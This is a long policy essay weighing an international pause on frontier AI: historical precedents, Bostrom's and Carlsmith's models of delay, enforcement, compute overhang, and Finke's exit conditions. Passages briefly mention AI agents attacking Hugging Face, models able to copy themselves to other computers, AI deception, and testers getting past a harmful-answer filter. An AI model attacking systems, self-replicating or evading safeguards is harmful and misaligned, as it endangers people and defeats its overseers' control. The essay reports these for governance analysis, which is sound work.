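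The Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs, is not a very encouraging precedent for a return to GPT-4 level. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, but someone who depends on Claude Fable 5 can't get the same work from a GPT-4-class model. CFC producers also had to keep making and selling the chemicals, so authorities could shut down production, whereas anyone can copy an open-weight model at almost no cost.

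A freeze at today's frontier is more like the 1963 test ban. Companies would keep their existing models, as the nuclear powers kept their weapons, and could still improve products in ways the limit allowed. That would make compliance much more attractive. It would also expose the limit to the same criticism as the test ban, which let the arms race continue through underground testing.

The versions also differ in how much cheating they could withstand. The ozone layer could withstand some illegal foam production, and the test ban survived a suspected nuclear test in 1979. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, so even a limit as successful as those on nuclear technology would be inadequate. One secret model slightly above GPT-4 would not pose that danger. Under a freeze at today's frontier, one breach that went far enough past the limit could matter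 more than years of compliance by everyone else.

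## What a long pause would cost, and who would bear it

Most of the technology limits that lasted deprived people of little, because they could get what they wanted in another way. A long AI pause would deprive them of more. Even a freeze at today's frontier, which would leave existing products in use, would delay whatever benefits stronger models might bring, and some people waiting for new medical treatments would die before those treatments arrived.

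### Income now, growth and medicine later

OpenAI and Anthropic earn tens of billions of dollars a year from models far more capable than GPT-4, so a return to that level would end most of their income. If development froze at today's frontier, they could keep selling those models, but their investors have paid for growth that depends on stronger ones. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that xAI raised $20 billion in one funding round to expand its infrastructure and develop AI. Shareholders, chipmakers and data-centre builders would lose money first. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) warns that a pause could also cause a recession and leave people fighting over a fixed stock of resources.

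The larger loss is what stronger AI might have achieved. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But Amodei sells AI, and much of his forecast concerns systems that do not exist yet. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI (artificial general intelligence, which could do nearly all human intellectual work) would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments must pass long clinical trials. On that view, a pause would do medical harm mainly by delaying AI far beyond today's.

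Developers might get some of the benefits without crossing the limit by building narrow or less autonomous systems for medicine and science. In a 2026 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that such systems could do a lot, but he expects people who rely on them to give up more of the benefits than supporters hope. He also considers harms that a pause would postpone, such as mass unemployment and AI-assisted biological weapons, and guesses that including them strengthens the case for restraint.

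How much risk is worth taking for AI's benefits depends on what those benefits are. Bostrom cites work by the economist Charles Jones, who finds that extra income matters less as people get richer, while extra years of life keep their value. A society that expects only faster growth from AI should therefore accept less risk than one that expects much longer lives.

### How much delay is a lower risk worth?

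Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) considers delay from a utilitarian point of view. Bostrom argues that every year without advanced technology wastes resources that could support vast numbers of people across the galaxies. But extinction would lose all those people, so safety matters far more than speed. By his estimate, a delay of over 10 million years could be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

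Matthew Barnett objects that this argument depends on several doubtful assumptions: that two galaxies of settlers are twice as good as one, that people alive today are replaceable, that benefits in the distant future count as much as benefits now, and that the delay would not make the eventual civilisation less valuable. He finds the last implausible, because if human values are so fragile that a slightly wrong AI could ruin the future, a million years of cultural and biological change could ruin it too. That objection is much weaker against a pause of five or ten years, which leaves little time for values to drift. His objection to treating people alive today as replaceable applies to a pause of any length.

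Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only those people. About 170,000 of them die every day, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease rather than to Russian roulette. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would keep their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence then raises life expectancy if

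(1 − risk of killing everyone) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

This compares launching at once with never launching, while a pause is a choice to launch later. In Bostrom's next model, safety research lowers the risk over time, but people go on dying while they wait:

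best delay in years = (1 / r) × ln[p(m + r) / (m − n)]

Here p is the initial risk, r is the yearly rate at which it falls, m is the current death rate and n is the death rate after success. Bostrom sets m at 2.5 per cent a year (1/40). If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year (r ≈ 0.105), the best delay is about eight months when p is 20 per cent and about nine years when p is 50 per cent.

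Carlsmith uses a death rate of 0.75 per cent, based on roughly 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. For a pause of a few years, this is a better figure than 2.5 per cent, which would mean 200 million deaths a year, whereas Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million. With Carlsmith's rate, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of 11 years instead of eight months. The true delay would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

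A simpler calculation gives the amount of safety that a pause must buy to break even. Suppose that superintelligence built now would have a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that success would make lives so long that the years spent waiting hardly count. Suppose also that the pause works everywhere and has no side effects. It breaks even when

(1 − m)ᵗ × (1 − risk after the pause) = 1 − 0.2

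where t is the length of the pause in years and m is the yearly loss from waiting. For people alive today, m is their death rate. For civilisation as a whole, it is the chance of a different fatal disaster, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which Carlsmith puts at 0.1 per cent a year. The table gives the highest risk that could remain after the pause for it to have been worthwhile.

| What waiting costs each year | 1-year pause | 5-year pause | 10-year pause |
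|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (other disasters, Carlsmith) | 19.9% | 19.6% | 19.2% |
| 0.75% (deaths, Carlsmith) | 19.4% | 16.9% | 13.7% |
| 2.5% (deaths, Bostrom) | 17.9% | 9.2% | Cannot break even |

At Carlsmith's death rate, a five-year pause would have to lower the risk by about three percentage points to benefit people alive today. At Bostrom's rate, a ten-year pause could never benefit them, because more than a fifth would die while waiting. Someone concerned mainly with future generations would use the first row, where lowering the risk by less than one percentage point is enough to justify a ten-year pause. Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight and concludes that a delay of at least a few years, and possibly quite a bit longer, would probably be worthwhile.

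The result also depends on the starting risk. If it were only 1 per cent, people alive today would lose more from a two-year pause than they could gain from removing the whole risk. Carlsmith therefore disagrees with advocates who would pause even for a risk that low, or who would wait for formal proof of safety, without asking how fast the risk was falling. But nobody can measure the starting risk, let alone a change of three percentage points. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei also objects to treating the danger as a roll of the dice, because the danger depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. If companies spent a five-year pause only on defending their market share, the risk might not fall at all.

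### Who can afford to wait

The averages combine groups whose interests conflict. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want superintelligence sooner than those who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore mean accepting more risk. People in poor countries are younger on average than people in rich ones, but they can still expect fewer remaining years of life.

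For poor people, this reasoning depends on how soon they would get the treatments. In Bostrom's model, everyone gets the longer life as soon as superintelligence succeeds. If rich countries got the treatments years earlier, poor people would face the danger of an early launch immediately but benefit only later, so they would have less reason to want speed.

In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as an argument for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI may kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the online discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would still quote its surgery comparison in favour of acceleration. The reply was that the interests of existing people are only one part of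 a fuller moral view.

Several of Bostrom's extensions to his model favour waiting longer. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them, and the best delay is longer once the model allows for this caution. A medical breakthrough without superintelligence could lengthen it further. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year delay would be no worse for them than a ten-year delay is now. Bostrom does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change his answer more than most of the factors he models in detail.

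### Whether safety research would progress

A pause reduces the risk only if alignment researchers can use the time. Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a halt at GPT-4 would hold them back. They learn by testing a method on a model and fixing what goes wrong. Under a cap, they could test only on GPT-4 or weaker models, which she thinks they could already align quite well. Before 2020, they had no general-purpose model to study, and Belrose thinks much of the theory they produced then turned out to be irrelevant or misleading. She also points out that MIRI has called its own efforts a failure.

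She also doubts that governments could stop capability research without stopping safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, made models both safer and more useful. If officials had to check whether each safety project might also improve capabilities before approving it, the field would slow down. In the comments on her essay, *AI pause will likely backfire*, a critic replied that several people had already questioned whether alignment research needs larger models.

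Amodei's view in 2023 partly supports Belrose. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that he thought a slowdown made little sense then, because models could not yet work coherently as autonomous agents or carry out serious deception, manipulation or cyberattacks. He now calls the situation "totally different". The agents that attacked Hugging Face gave researchers a real failure to examine, whereas earlier debates had relied mostly on imagined systems. A 2023 freeze would have prevented that attack, but it would also have denied researchers the chance to learn from it. Supporters of an early pause thought GPT-4 was already strong enough for useful safety work, and researchers had hardly begun to study it when the open letter appeared.

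Amodei's view supports the opposite conclusion about a freeze at today's frontier. The Indian Express quotes him calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Researchers can study how these models work internally, test them for deception and improve the security around them without training anything stronger. So Belrose's argument is a good reason to regret a freeze in 2023, but a weak reason to oppose a pause of a few years now.

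The case for ending a pause could become stronger as researchers solve the easier safety problems. Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest just after developers have a system ready to become AGI. Progress is then very fast for weeks or months, fast for about another year, moderate for several more years and very slow after that. He concludes that developers should often move quickly towards AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it. On these assumptions, a halt at GPT-4 level comes too early. But the phases are guesses, and a late pause works only if developers can recognise the right moment and still stop. If models already help to build their successors, developers may have little time to do so.

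Some researchers expect to need far more time than Bostrom's model recommends. *We're not ready*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that adequate information security could take years to build, that nobody can predict when the necessary breakthroughs in alignment will come, and that even decades might not be enough. Lifland also expects the work to take many years, even if AI speeds it up. *We're not ready* favors a pause that the whole world begins at once, but expresses less certainty about one that only some developers join.

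How long alignment research would take depends partly on who does it. Carlsmith considers human researchers too few and too slow for the harder versions of the alignment problem, so he wants AI systems to do much of the work. To allow this, a pause would have to leave researchers with access to strong models and enough chips to run many copies. That conflicts with a full stop to chip production, and with a return to GPT-4 level, which would take away the most capable assistants. It also makes enforcement harder, because a model that can do alignment research can probably work on better training methods too.

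Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would use the pause to enhance human intelligence first, then leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Carlsmith expects any method that changes biological brains to take more than a decade, since scientists would have to develop it, apply it and then wait for the enhanced people to do the research. Copying a human brain into a computer could produce faster researchers, but he thinks the technology is far off and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. Yudkowsky and Soares's plan therefore needs a much longer pause than a plan that relies on existing models.

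### Surveillance as training gets cheaper

The longer a pause lasts, the more widely it must be enforced. Matthew Barnett infers from an estimate of the human brain's computation that about 10²⁴ FLOP should eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. That much computation cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban raised hardware costs by 1,000 per cent, a decade of ordinary progress might cancel the increase. The system might also be small, since a human brain weighs 1.4 kilograms and uses 12 watts.

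Barnett concludes that if these trends continue, governments probably could not sustain a pause for more than a few decades without a global police state. They would have to control what people do on ordinary computers, and perhaps which algorithms they discuss. He does not accuse pause advocates of wanting this, and he says his conclusion is uncertain.

To illustrate what such a state might look like, he quotes a scene from an earlier essay by Bostrom on technologies that would let almost anyone cause a catastrophe. In the scene, everyone must wear a "freedom tag" around the neck at all times. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to a computer for analysis. When the computer detects something suspicious, an official in a monitoring station looks at the recording and can question the wearer or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.

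No current pause proposal comes close to this. The inspections in the MIRI draft agreement would mostly affect companies, and limits on research would mostly affect the relatively few people who can advance frontier AI. Ordinary computer users would become targets only if a dangerous training run could fit on hardware like theirs.

How soon enforcement would require intrusive searches depends on the limit. Training a GPT-4-level model already takes so few chips that a return to that level would require such searches from the start. Under a freeze at today's frontier, if the compute needed fell threefold a year, ten H100s running for a year could match GPT-6 Astra's training after about eight years. A ban on hardware progress would not change that estimate, because it assumes only better algorithms. Limits on research could push the date back by decades.

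The main reply to Barnett is that governments can end a pause before they need such powers, and most would probably prefer to. Carlsmith thinks controls on compute could hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years. He does not expect them to work for decades without restrictions on algorithms, and he finds the surveillance needed to enforce those restrictions worldwide much more frightening than chip inspections. He also expects the early years of a pause to be the most valuable for alignment research. If he is right, ending the pause after a few years would avoid the worst surveillance and keep much of the benefit.

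Barnett doubts that governments would end a pause in time. If they demanded proof that a new model was safe, he expects that developers could not supply it within six months and perhaps not for decades, so officials would keep extending the pause. Bostrom adds that the people in charge may always belong to a group that gains from waiting, because few of them are very old or very sick. The pause's institutions could also outlast it. Barnett compares them to communist rule in East Germany, which still affects how people there vote more than three decades after it ended. A fixed end date would force governments to defend each extension in public, though it would not remove these dangers.

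### Owners, armies and excluded states

A pause would also determine who keeps power over AI. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If a cap protected the two companies from newcomers, they would need less money for training and could spend more on lobbying, including for rules that kept competitors below the limit. Under the hardwired pause, they might own the only models that new chips could run.

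Such profits make companies' calls for restraint look suspicious. Alberto notes that some people read Amodei's first essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing. But a long pause would also deprive these companies of the growth their investors expect, so profit would be an odd motive for seeking one. Governments could also reduce the companies' advantage by controlling the prices of approved models.

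An exemption for national security could be more dangerous than a commercial monopoly. Bostrom warns that it would move AI work from companies to the armed forces, which put more emphasis on destructive uses and have less public oversight. Alignment work might also be less competent there. If the military alone had the strongest models, the few people who controlled them could more easily seize power. An exemption would also undermine the international agreement, since other states could not tell a permitted military project from a breakout. But the United States and China might refuse to sign without an exemption. An agreement that banned all new frontier systems and had effective inspections might avoid some of these dangers.

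States that are behind would have their own objection. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, which Alberto quotes, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" over the technology. The accusation has some basis, because Amodei wants to keep restricting chip exports and insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Smaller countries would depend on foreign companies for access to the best models, with little power to negotiate the terms. If stronger AI would have made them richer, they would also lose growth that they need more than frontier countries do.

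Racing ahead can concentrate power too, as explained in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the Oxford philosopher's views. While progress is steady, a laboratory that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. If AI begins to improve itself rapidly, the first laboratory to reach that point could effectively be many years ahead, and its owners or government might become too powerful for anyone to challenge. A pause before that point would preserve an unequal distribution of power, but perhaps a less unequal one than the race would produce.

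Whether a pause adds to this danger depends largely on who enforces it. Carlsmith is fairly relaxed about regulation within a country. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them, and several manufacturers still compete. An AI regulator could likewise approve or stop a training run without owning the model, and companies could still keep their methods secret from their rivals.

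Carlsmith thinks this separation could break down between rival states. To judge whether an American model was safe, an international body would need to know how it worked, and the US government would assume that any Chinese staff would pass the information to Beijing. The two governments could share everything, but then the leader would lose its advantage in methods and any secret project would benefit. They could also merge their work into one project, or one country could become strong enough to impose the rules on everyone else. Carlsmith worries most about one country or coalition, even a democratic one, using AI-powered military superiority to enforce restraint.

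Carlsmith also criticises safety advocates who dismiss the opposite danger, that democracies might restrain themselves and let an authoritarian state gain a permanent advantage. An agreement that held every country in its present position would avoid this in principle, but one that in practice gave China time to catch up or access to American methods might not. To limit abuse by the enforcers, he suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring transparency and including sunset clauses, which end a power on a fixed date unless governments renew it. However, dividing the enforcers' powers would make them slower to act against a breakout.

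### Carlsmith's case for building the brakes

After weighing these costs, Carlsmith still favours restraint. He argues that if humanity might need more time to survive the development of superintelligence, having no way to slow down amounts to a plan to die in the cases where it does. He wants governments to start "building the brakes", meaning the technical and political ability to slow or stop AI development if the evidence warrants it.

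Many of the losses from a pause would begin only when governments halted development. Preparing chip registers, inspection methods and legal powers would not stop companies from training stronger models or delay any medical benefits from them. If the danger turned out to be small, society would have paid for some monitoring it did not need. Officials could also misuse the power to stop AI development or use it too early. But society would still lose far less by preparing than by halting at GPT-4 level before anyone knows whether that is necessary.

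Carlsmith also wants restraint to continue in stages instead of ending with one long pause. At each new level of capability, developers would have to meet a safety standard before going further. Regulators could adjust the standard as they learned more, or if secret projects began to catch up. A permanent cap at GPT-4 level does not fit this approach, because it would stay in place whatever researchers discovered. A freeze at today's frontier could serve as one stage if the agreement specified what developers must show before moving on.

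He is unsure whether rival states could make this work for more than a few years, mainly because algorithms are hard to control and safety reviews could reveal secrets. He thinks safety advocates should not abandon technical research to work only for a ban, because that research could still save lives if no ban came or if one collapsed. He also thinks permanently refusing to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake.

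Carlsmith responds to those who call large-scale restraint politically impossible by repeating a comparison from Yudkowsky and Soares. In the Second World War, the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. But they were fighting an enemy that had already attacked them, whereas many governments and voters do not yet believe that AI could kill everyone. Carlsmith considers this lack of political will the first and most important obstacle, and expects it to shrink only if people see stronger evidence of the danger.

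## How a pause would end

Carlsmith's staged restraint depends on governments lifting a limit as deliberately as they set it. A pause could end in four ways:

- It could expire on a fixed date, like the six months in the 2023 open letter.
- Governments could lift it because developers had met a safety condition.
- It could collapse after a breakout, when the other parties abandon the limit to catch up.
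- Governments could raise the limit in small steps, so that the pause gradually turned into pacing.

A limit can also disappear for reasons unrelated to safety. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* mentions a repeal after a rival's startling advance and a court ruling that the limit is illegal. In both cases, as when a pause expires on a fixed date, developers could go overnight from a strict limit to none. How far AI capabilities would then jump depends on the overhang, meaning the unused chips and methods that built up during the pause.

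### The size of the jump

The performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). If that growth continued through a five-year pause, hardware alone would allow a training run about 100 times larger by the end (2.5⁵ ≈ 98). Recent growth has been faster. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it would grow about 380-fold in five years.

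Better methods add to the jump. If *h* is the yearly growth of the largest cluster and *a* is again the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, then after t years:

jump in effective training compute = hᵗ × aᵗ

The second factor, better methods, counts only if the pause held capability at one level, for instance because regulators kept lowering the compute cap. Under a fixed cap, developers would use better methods as they found them, so only the hardware factor would remain when the cap ended.

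The table assumes capability stayed at one level for five years. Where research is restricted, effort falls to a tenth, which is Scher's guess for a credible ban, and the logarithm of *a* falls in proportion.

| What happens during the pause | Jump if a = 3 | Jump if a = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters grow and research continues | 24,000-fold | 760,000-fold |
| Clusters grow, research is restricted | 170-fold | 240-fold |
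| Clusters stay the same size, research continues | 240-fold | 7,800-fold |
| Clusters stay the same size, research is restricted | 1.7-fold | 2.4-fold |

On the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 760,000-fold jump equals about 2.3 units, more than twice the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. With both restrictions and the same *a*, the jump is only 0.15 units. These are rough estimates, because they extend the scale far beyond any training run so far.

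The largest cluster could still grow after chip production ended, because a developer could buy or rent existing chips. The top laboratories don't use much of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. It puts the largest known data centre at about 700,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has perhaps 30 to 45 million. Pooling all of them would allow a training run 40 to 60 times larger than that data centre could support. That isn't practical, because the chips have many owners and most are busy with other work, but a several-fold increase is plausible.

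The three versions of the scenario also start with different hardware overhangs. In three months, a data centre with 700,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 110 times GPT-4's training compute but less than twice the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. A return to GPT-4 level would start with an overhang of about 100-fold. A freeze at today's frontier would start with very little, as would a freeze in 2023.

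### Belrose's objection and the replies

Overhang was one of Nora Belrose's main reasons for opposing a pause in 2023. She thinks most of the danger from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps, which leave developers little time to see and correct what a model does wrong. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* quotes her calculation that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, so AI systems would be at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times after twenty. Her figures are lower than the 100-fold increase in five years because they leave out growing spending on clusters.

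PauseAI replies that it would also pause relevant hardware improvements, and that nobody should lift the pause until developers know how to build safe AI, even on better chips. Restricting hardware would reduce the overhang but would require a more demanding agreement. Waiting until developers know how to build safe AI works only if governments choose when the pause ends, and not if a breakout or a court ends it first.

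Another reply is that a pause would reduce the investment behind the overhang. AI Impacts describes how progress in AI leads to more progress, because better models bring in revenue that pays for larger clusters, and the promise of still better ones attracts investors and researchers. Developers also learn from each large run how to manage the next. After a pause, they might therefore resume at the old rate instead of jumping to where they would have been without it. AI Impacts expects a result between these two but does not know where.

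Chip sales data give this reply some support. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If successful new models set off a surge in chip-building, a long period without new models should slow chip-building down. But the effect would be weaker now than in a 2023 freeze, because companies already need huge numbers of chips to serve customers with existing models, and most pause proposals would let them continue.

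AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* found no similar jumps in other technologies. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a close comparison would need a technology whose main input kept growing while a ban prevented its use. *Cruxes for overhang* expresses doubt that a good historical parallel exists.

Governments could also release the overhang in steps. AI Impacts prefers a gradually rising ceiling, or safety audits of training runs, to letting the ceiling lapse. Suppose clusters have grown 98-fold during a pause, and the authority then doubles the permitted training compute every six months. If clusters stopped growing then, the ceiling would reach their size after 3.3 years. If they kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would take almost ten years, because the ceiling would rise fourfold a year and gain on them by a factor of only 1.6 a year.

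A gradual exit would need inspections for years after the pause had officially ended. Belrose doubts that governments would keep to a gradual schedule. If countries outside the pause were catching up, those inside would be under pressure to lift it quickly.

### How a temporary pause becomes permanent

Fear of the jump could also stop governments from ending a pause. If the hardware overhang grows 2.5-fold a year, it reaches about 100-fold after five years and 9,500-fold after ten. Officials deciding each year whether to extend the pause would see ending it as more dangerous each time, even if safety research had gone well.

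They would also lack an agreed standard for safety. PauseAI wants the pause to last until there is "good enough consensus" on how to build aligned AI of any power, but elsewhere on the same page it says the pause should last until "provably safe AI" becomes possible. These are different standards, since experts can agree on a method without a mathematical proof. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that many AI developers consider provable safety intractable. PauseAI acknowledges Bostrom's worry that a pause might make all AI development taboo and says that clear conditions for resuming would prevent this, but a condition that nobody knows how to meet would not prevent it.

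Some groups would benefit from extending a pause, such as the owners of the best permitted models and states that would otherwise fall further behind. Finke warns that these groups might work to keep an agreement in force after safe development had become possible. Companies that wanted to resume development would have an incentive to satisfy the wording of a condition for ending the pause without making AI safe.

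International law can make leaving a treaty difficult too. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty with no exit clause generally ends only if all its parties consent. A state can appeal to a fundamental change of circumstances, but the convention defines this narrowly. Finke thinks the definition might cover a case where a non-member gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

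### Germany's three-month moratorium

Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium shows how a pause with a fixed end date can become permanent. German law had provided for a gradual exit from nuclear power since 2002. In late 2010, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years (Associated Press, 2011).

Three days after the Fukushima accident began in Japan on 11 March 2011, the German government announced a three-month moratorium to review the safety of the country's nuclear plants. The seven oldest plants stopped producing power, and an eighth was already offline, according to *After Fukushima*, an account by BASE, Germany's nuclear waste safety office. Tens of thousands of people demonstrated for a complete exit from nuclear power. Within weeks, Stefan Mappus, a close ally of Chancellor Angela Merkel and a supporter of nuclear power, lost a state election,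 DW reports.

An ethics commission advised that Germany could give up nuclear power within a decade, and at the end of May the government announced that it would do so by 2022. Germany's report for a Europe-wide stress test, completed after that decision, found that its plants were highly robust against external events and safety system failures. The government had not made restarting the closed plants depend on any particular finding, so the favourable result did not lead to a restart.

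The moratorium expired on 15 June, but the law closing the plants was not yet in force. DW's *Moratorium over* (2011) reports that operators could have earned an extra €500,000 a day by restarting the plants for a few weeks. One company, RWE, was still considering it, but none showed signs of preparing to restart. A Green party leader said a restart would be a provocation. When the new law took effect on 6 August, all eight plants lost their authorisation to produce power.

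A government can regret a ban and still keep it, as Germany's has with nuclear power. The country closed its last three reactors in April 2023. In January 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the exit a serious strategic mistake, according to Digi24's *Friedrich Merz*. By April he was saying that the decision was not open to revision, the Russian news site Lenta.ru (2026) reported, citing the news agency TASS. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) quotes a letter from former plant managers and other experts who consider a restart technically feasible.

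Germany's three-month pause was not the only cause of its exit from nuclear power. In 2011 the country returned to a phase-out plan it had dropped only months before. It also had other sources of electricity, and no rival country gained a decisive advantage from its decision. An AI pause would create stronger pressure to resume than Germany faced.

A closed reactor becomes harder to restart over time as operators dismantle equipment and staff leave. At Philippsburg, for example, demolition crews blew up the cooling towers in 2020. Stopped AI development could instead become easier to restart each year, because chips and methods improve. A long AI pause could therefore prove as durable as Germany's nuclear phase-out and still end in a sudden jump in capabilities.

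### The *Objectives and Exit* proposal

In a paper presented at a workshop in July 2026, Finke considers how the parties to an AI agreement should plan its end. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap training compute, and that none of them can remotely switch off another's chips. The cap would rise when a "relaxation condition" is met, and the agreement would end when a "termination condition" is met. Finke reviews arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and finds that none states what would have to be achieved for the treaty to end. They mostly regulate how a single state may leave.

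Finke judges possible conditions for ending a pause by four criteria. Accuracy gets the most weight, and means that the condition reflects the real level of risk even when companies or states try to manipulate it. The other three, in descending order of weight, are how much freedom the condition leaves each state, whether everyone can tell if developers have met it, and whether earlier treaties have used something similar.

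| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | States' freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| One shared worldwide AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| No harmful incidents involving AI | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Expiry on a set date | Low | High | Medium | High |
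| Conditions left to a later stage | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks, unemployment and other effects of AI. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues combines several of these conditions. It would end only after experts agreed that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse were in place, and a globally monitored project was developing AI cautiously.

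The medium rating for an absence of incidents seems generous. Finke concedes that safe behaviour by permitted models is poor evidence about stronger ones, and that someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an incident deliberately.

The paper recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would have to agree to them. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This approach follows the ozone treaties, in which states first committed themselves to research and agreed on binding limits two years later. Finke would instead put the limits in place at the start and leave only the exit conditions for later.

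The plan lets parties sign before they have defined safe AI. Its weakness is that if negotiations fail, the agreement could end with five years of overhang and no safety standard. Finke acknowledges that developers who expected a fixed limit to lapse would use the remaining time to prepare. A rule that raised the cap slowly after a failed negotiation would reduce this danger.

A party could also leave early after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which an outside state obtains enough chips to match the leaders and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to stay ahead. But a withdrawing member might already have a data centre. It could prepare its code and data during the notice period, then start training the day the period ended.

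### Conditional pauses and who decides

A pause can have a condition for starting as well as for ending. Development continues until a model reaches a dangerous level in agreed tests, then stops until the developer shows that it can control the danger. A regulator might require a stop once a model can reliably complete most of the steps needed to copy itself to other computers. Anthropic made a voluntary pledge of this kind, to pause when its safety measures fell behind, but later abandoned it.

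Conditional pauses are easier to accept because nobody gives up a model before there is evidence that it is dangerous. They also come later, when researchers have stronger models to study. Several short stops would build up less overhang than a single long one. An open-ended pause is simpler to explain and harder to manipulate, and it doesn't depend on a test catching the danger in time. A return to GPT-4 level could hardly be conditional, since it would withdraw models that might pass the tests.

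To resume, a developer could pass further tests or submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Finke's example shows that passing a test can be unreliable evidence of safety. Outside testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get past a filter against harmful answers. They succeeded on many questions, but none got past it on every question. When the developers opened a public challenge, several testers did so within five days. If the first result had been enough to end a pause, the pause would have ended too early. A safety case can cover more than one test, but someone still has to judge whether the argument holds.

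Developers have an interest in a favourable judgement. A council of experts would be more independent, but Finke expects governments to resist being bound by it. Governments might weigh unemployment against rogue AI differently from the council, or accept more or less risk. Finke suggests surveying American and Chinese experts on which dangers matter and which methods could address them, but expects no clear majority at present.

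If governments must all agree, each has a veto, and the effect of that veto depends on what happens if they don't agree. Under an open-ended pause like PauseAI's, a state that benefits from the limit can prolong it by refusing every safety case. Under Finke's plan, a state that wants to resume development can reject every proposed condition and wait for the five years to run out. Finke suggests that only some of the parties might need to agree, but neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a rule that lets other parties outvote it.

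A right to withdraw would weaken any such body further, because a state that disagreed with its decision could give notice and leave. Finke would omit that right if no state outside the agreement could build frontier AI. An early agreement might meet that condition, because the United States, China and countries that depend on them control the chip supply. The American and Chinese governments would then have to sign without knowing what standard must be met for their obligations to end.
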